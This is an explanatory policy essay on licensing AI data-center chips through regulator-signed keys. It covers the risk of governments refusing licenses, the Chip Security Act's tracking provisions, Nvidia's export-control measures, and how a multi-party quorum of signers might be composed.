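A chip could check a separate public key for each regulator, or one key that the regulators share. With separate keys, everyone could see which regulators had approved a suspicious license, but the membership could not change because the keys would be built into the circuit. With a shared key, the members could change, but they would need to publish their approvals separately to show who had approved a license.

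### What a government could do with the power to refuse

A government can order a company on its territory to sign a certificate or license. On the web, the police or a spy agency could use a false certificate obtained this way to impersonate a site. Certificate transparency has made that riskier, because the site's owner may find the certificate in a log. A license signed under orders would look like any other, so it would be hard to detect unless licenses were logged too.

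Refusal is probably the bigger danger with chips, because a government would only have to tell its regulator to stop signing, without seizing anything or sending anyone abroad. If each chip had two of Petrie's sample licenses, one in use and one spare, another country's data centers would stop in under two weeks. The government could also present the refusal as an administrative delay.

The eMudhra case is a mild example of this kind of dependence. Decisions by American companies reportedly stopped two Indian government websites from loading, but the sites could switch to another CA. A government that lost access to every foreign CA could still set up its own and ask people to install its root certificate, because the owner of a computer can normally add one. The owner of a licensed chip can't add a new licensing authority in this way.

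Courts offer some protection, but protecting a chip owner would be harder than protecting a website. The order that delayed DigiCert's revocation only had to keep things as they were for a few days. An owner refused a license would need a court to make the authority sign one before the chips used up the work their current license allowed. A foreign owner might also have to sue in the country that refused the license. A log of refusals would help prove the case, but even after a favorable judgment, the chips would still need a signed license to keep running.

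Governments have a reason to refuse licenses sparingly. Foreign customers who fear refusal will buy chips elsewhere if they can, and the issuing country would lose both sales and control. This restraint works only if customers have good alternatives, so it would be weakest where one country's chips are far ahead.

### Should the chipmaker decide?

CNAS, which wants licenses partly to enforce export controls, would let either a regulator or the manufacturer issue them. A manufacturer knows its chips and already sends them firmware. Petrie would leave the decision to regulators, because a chipmaker in that role would have to refuse its own customers.

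Recent events support Petrie. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked in his opening statement whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A company can follow every rule when it makes a sale and still gain from selling to customers it should have doubted.

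Nvidia is taking on more of a supervisor's role. On 30 November, it announced that it would expand its export control programs. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New* that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. A chipmaker can therefore impose conditions on its customers after a sale, though Nvidia did so only under heavy pressure from Congress.

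The same hearing gave reasons to doubt a government issuer. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged that Huang's friends in the Trump administration stood to make money from chip sales to China. Whether or not the allegation is fair, a licensing agency would constantly face others like it, because each of its decisions would be worth a great deal to someone. Congress is already reluctant to leave export licenses, the permits for selling chips abroad, to the executive branch alone. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block some of them (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*).

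### Nvidia, its industry and Beijing

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this line while arguing for the bill. The three objections don't apply equally to chip licenses. A security block in Petrie's 2025 design contains only a public key and accepts only licenses, so it gives nobody a way into the chip or its data. "Backdoor" better describes the firmware design, in which the authority could withhold licenses until an owner installed new code. "Kill switch" is fair for both designs if the licenses are short, because refusing a renewal has the same effect as switching the chip off a few days later.

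The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mechanism meant to counter smuggling would also be in chips that the US government, its allies and critical industries use. An attacker who found a flaw in it might learn where those chips are or disable them. This concern is stronger for licenses than for location checks, because a licensed chip contains circuits designed to stop it. Petrie's designs have no "stop" command for an attacker to forge, but they can discard a chip's allowance when they detect tampering. An attacker who could trigger that detector remotely could therefore disable the chip.

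The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff seem to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, which concerns tracking, a much smaller step than licensing. Licensing is still untested, since nobody has publicly shown a working prototype.

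China would be unlikely to accept licenses from an American agency, however well the agency protected its keys, because its objection is political. When Congress moved to put three chip bills into the annual defense bill in July 2026, the Chinese government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A scheme for enforcing export controls does not need China's consent, as a treaty to limit AI development would, but it would give China another reason to build its own chips.

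### What the Chip Security Act would require

No US law requires AI chips to have a license to run. The closest bill, the Chip Security Act, covers chips' location, not permission to operate them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced on 26 March that the committee had approved it. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster lead the bill in the House, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal for members' support. Senator Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate, according to Huizenga's office.

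On 28 June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version as an addition to the defense bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-center AI chips that leave the country. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another that Commerce names. It could be any of the following:

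- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still has them all
- a location check that times a chip's replies to a landmark server
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

None of these checks disables a chip. If a check fails, Commerce may require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and anyone who broke the rules faces penalties under existing export law.

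The June version also states that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A chip license clearly fits that description. The clause means that the bill does not order Commerce to require such mechanisms, so CAIS Action Fund went too far when it claimed, quoting similar wording, that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Another clause preserves the department's other powers under export law. The bill does not settle whether those powers allow Commerce to make a license check a condition of exporting chips, which is a question for the courts.

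Lawmakers have considered going further. The Senate bill of May 2025 defines a chip security mechanism as almost any security feature in software, firmware or hardware, according to U.S. Congress records. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the bill also directs the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of certain chips. Huizenga's June text drops that phrase but asks Commerce to study ways to prevent tampering and any other suitable method of preventing unauthorized use, which would include a license.

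The June text is weaker than the committee's March version in other ways. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes parts of the March version, which required reliable verification of chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text required verification only as far as Commerce recommended it. The March version also required companies to report failed checks, but the June text let Commerce decide whether to require this. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", since an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to show them.

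If the June deadlines became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would report to Congress in about July 2027, propose rules in about September and have them in force by the end of the year. Stronger mechanisms could come after a further study due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have two years to require them. A license check added this way might not arrive until the end of 2030.

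Some parts of the bill would still help a future licensing authority. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip, its location and its current user, which an authority would need to decide whose requests to approve. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. But the bill doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so the record would leave out a large share of the world's AI chips, and other countries might see it as a tool for monitoring everyone except Americans. The bill also doesn't direct Commerce to require any location check that needs physical changes to hardware, which suits a firmware update but would exclude anything like Petrie's thousands of security blocks.

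The final text of the defense bill was still unpublished on 4 December 2026. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Scott, whose approval the chip bills still needed, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico). Faisal reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so some version of the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though the wording on kill switches could still change.

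### Who should sit in a quorum

If several bodies sign each license, their independence matters as much as their number. Requiring signatures from three agencies of one government would make it harder for a thief to forge a license, but the same president or prime minister could give orders to all three. The signers need to have different employers, answer to different courts and, ideally, have different interests in the outcome.

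| Possible member | Reason to include it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker | Knows the chips and can reach their owners | Profits from the customers it would judge |
| The exporting country's regulator | Has legal power over the chipmaker | Can cut off other countries |
| Regulators of allied countries | Can stop one government from acting alone | May follow the exporter's lead |
| The regulator where the chips are | Gives buyers a voice and knows local companies | May protect local smugglers |
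| A rival power's regulator | Makes secret licenses for one side difficult | May block licenses to gain an advantage |
| An international body | Has no chip industry of its own | Depends on governments for money and staff |

The right mix of licensors depends on the purpose of the licenses. Export controls are meant to deny chips to certain countries, so nobody would give those countries a vote. Regulators from the exporting country and its allies would be enough. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the chipmaking equipment companies ASML and Tokyo Electron, would be natural candidates because they already take part in controls on that equipment. Importing countries would have to trust a group they didn't belong to, and some would refuse to buy chips on those terms.

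A treaty between rivals needs a different arrangement. If both the American and the Chinese regulator had to sign every license, either country could halt the other's data centers by not signing, and neither would agree to that. If one signature were enough, each country could license its own secret projects.

One compromise would require signatures from the regulator in the chip's country and two of four outside members. A government that wanted to license a secret project would then need two outsiders to cooperate, and the outsiders could shut down a country's chips only if three of the four refused to sign. Requiring three outside signatures would make secret licenses harder but would let any two outsiders block a country. The members could enforce the rule with a single key split into two parts, one held by the local regulator and the other shared among the outsiders.

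This arrangement would also help against smuggling, because a chip taken to another country would still need a signature from the regulator in the first one. But a chip sold lawfully abroad would need that signature too, so the first country would keep a veto over it. The members could create new shares and give the second country the local part, if they had issued keys in batches small enough for all the chips on one key to move together.

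The chipmaker is probably the worst candidate for a seat on the licensing body. It already signs the firmware, so signing licenses would give it a part in both decisions. Every member needs a named deputy and a deadline for answering, because a missing signature has the same effect on a chip whether the regulator refused or was on holiday.
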